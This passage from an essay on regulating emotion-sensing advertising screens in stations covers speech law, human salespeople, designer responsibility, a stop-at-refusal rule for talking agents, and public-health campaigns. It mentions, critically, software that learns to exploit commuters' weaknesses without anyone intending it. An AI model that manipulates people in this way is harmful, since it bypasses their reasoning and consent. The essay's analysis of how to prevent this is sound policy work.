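Advertisers could object that knowing one's audience is part of speaking well. A busker plays something cheerful when the crowd looks bored, and it would be absurd to forbid her to look at people's faces. The restriction should therefore apply to automated assessment, which passers-by cannot see and which a company can repeat on thousands of people a day. Advertisers could still use any message, so the bank could tell everyone on the concourse that they deserved a treat.

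Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include political messages. If they covered only commercial advertising, a bakery could not target commuters who seemed hungry, but a political party could still pick out frightened commuters and show them a poster about crime. A ban on inferring moods that applied to all speakers would be fairer, and American courts would probably accept it more readily than a rule that depended on the subject of the message. The rule that keeps loan advertisements away from eviction hearings is more open to legal challenge, because officials have to read an advertisement to know whether the rule applies. That is a good reason to keep the list of such places short and the restricted subjects narrow.

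Requiring permission for each advertisement would be much worse, because it would let an official choose between candidates or causes. A permit for a sensing system avoids this as long as the authority never sees the advertisements.

### Salespeople who adapt

Human salespeople also notice hesitation and change their pitch, but a customer can see them doing it. The relationship can differ too. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and those terms vary. Someone who walks into a furniture shop expects a salesman to try to sell her a sofa. If he stood in a station instead, picked out commuters who looked upset and offered them credit cards, most people would object to him as well. The standard need not be stricter for machines than for people. But one man can approach only a few commuters an hour, so there is little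 need to regulate him, whereas a company can run the same program on every screen in the network.

He also knows what he is doing, whereas software can learn to exploit people's weaknesses without anyone intending it. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) asks how to judge influence with no identifiable human intention behind it. One answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, is to hold designers responsible if they did not take enough care to prevent manipulative methods. This suits a station screen well, because an inspector can find out whether the operator ever checked what its software had learned.

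Openly giving good reasons can also go too far. The encyclopedia describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has said the arguments are unwelcome. According to the encyclopedia, this is probably not manipulation, but it is plainly an imposition. A decent salesman stops when a customer says no, if only out of embarrassment. A talking agent feels no embarrassment, so its operator should be required to program it to stop at the first refusal and not to approach the same person again while she is in view.

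### Useful public messages

A rule against reading moods need not stop a station from using cameras to alert staff when someone is in distress near the edge of a platform, because alerting staff is not persuasion. Such cameras raise questions about surveillance and accuracy, but an authority can address those separately, as France did when it listed the events it would allow cameras to detect during the Olympics.

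Health campaigns are harder to judge. A city might want to show stop-smoking messages to people who look anxious, assuming they are about to smoke. The aim is good, and on the harm-based account the campaign may be justified if it works. But *The Ethics of Generative AI* argues that a good aim does not remove the ethical problem when the process bypasses people's reasoning or consent. A public body also has less excuse for secrecy than a shop, since it can explain the campaign to residents beforehand and publish the results. If the city can't persuade residents that reading their faces is necessary, it can show the message to everyone.

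Most public messages work just as well without personalisation. A heat warning depends on the temperature, and a platform change notice depends on the timetable. A helpline number can be displayed to everyone, including people who hide their distress too well for a camera to detect it.
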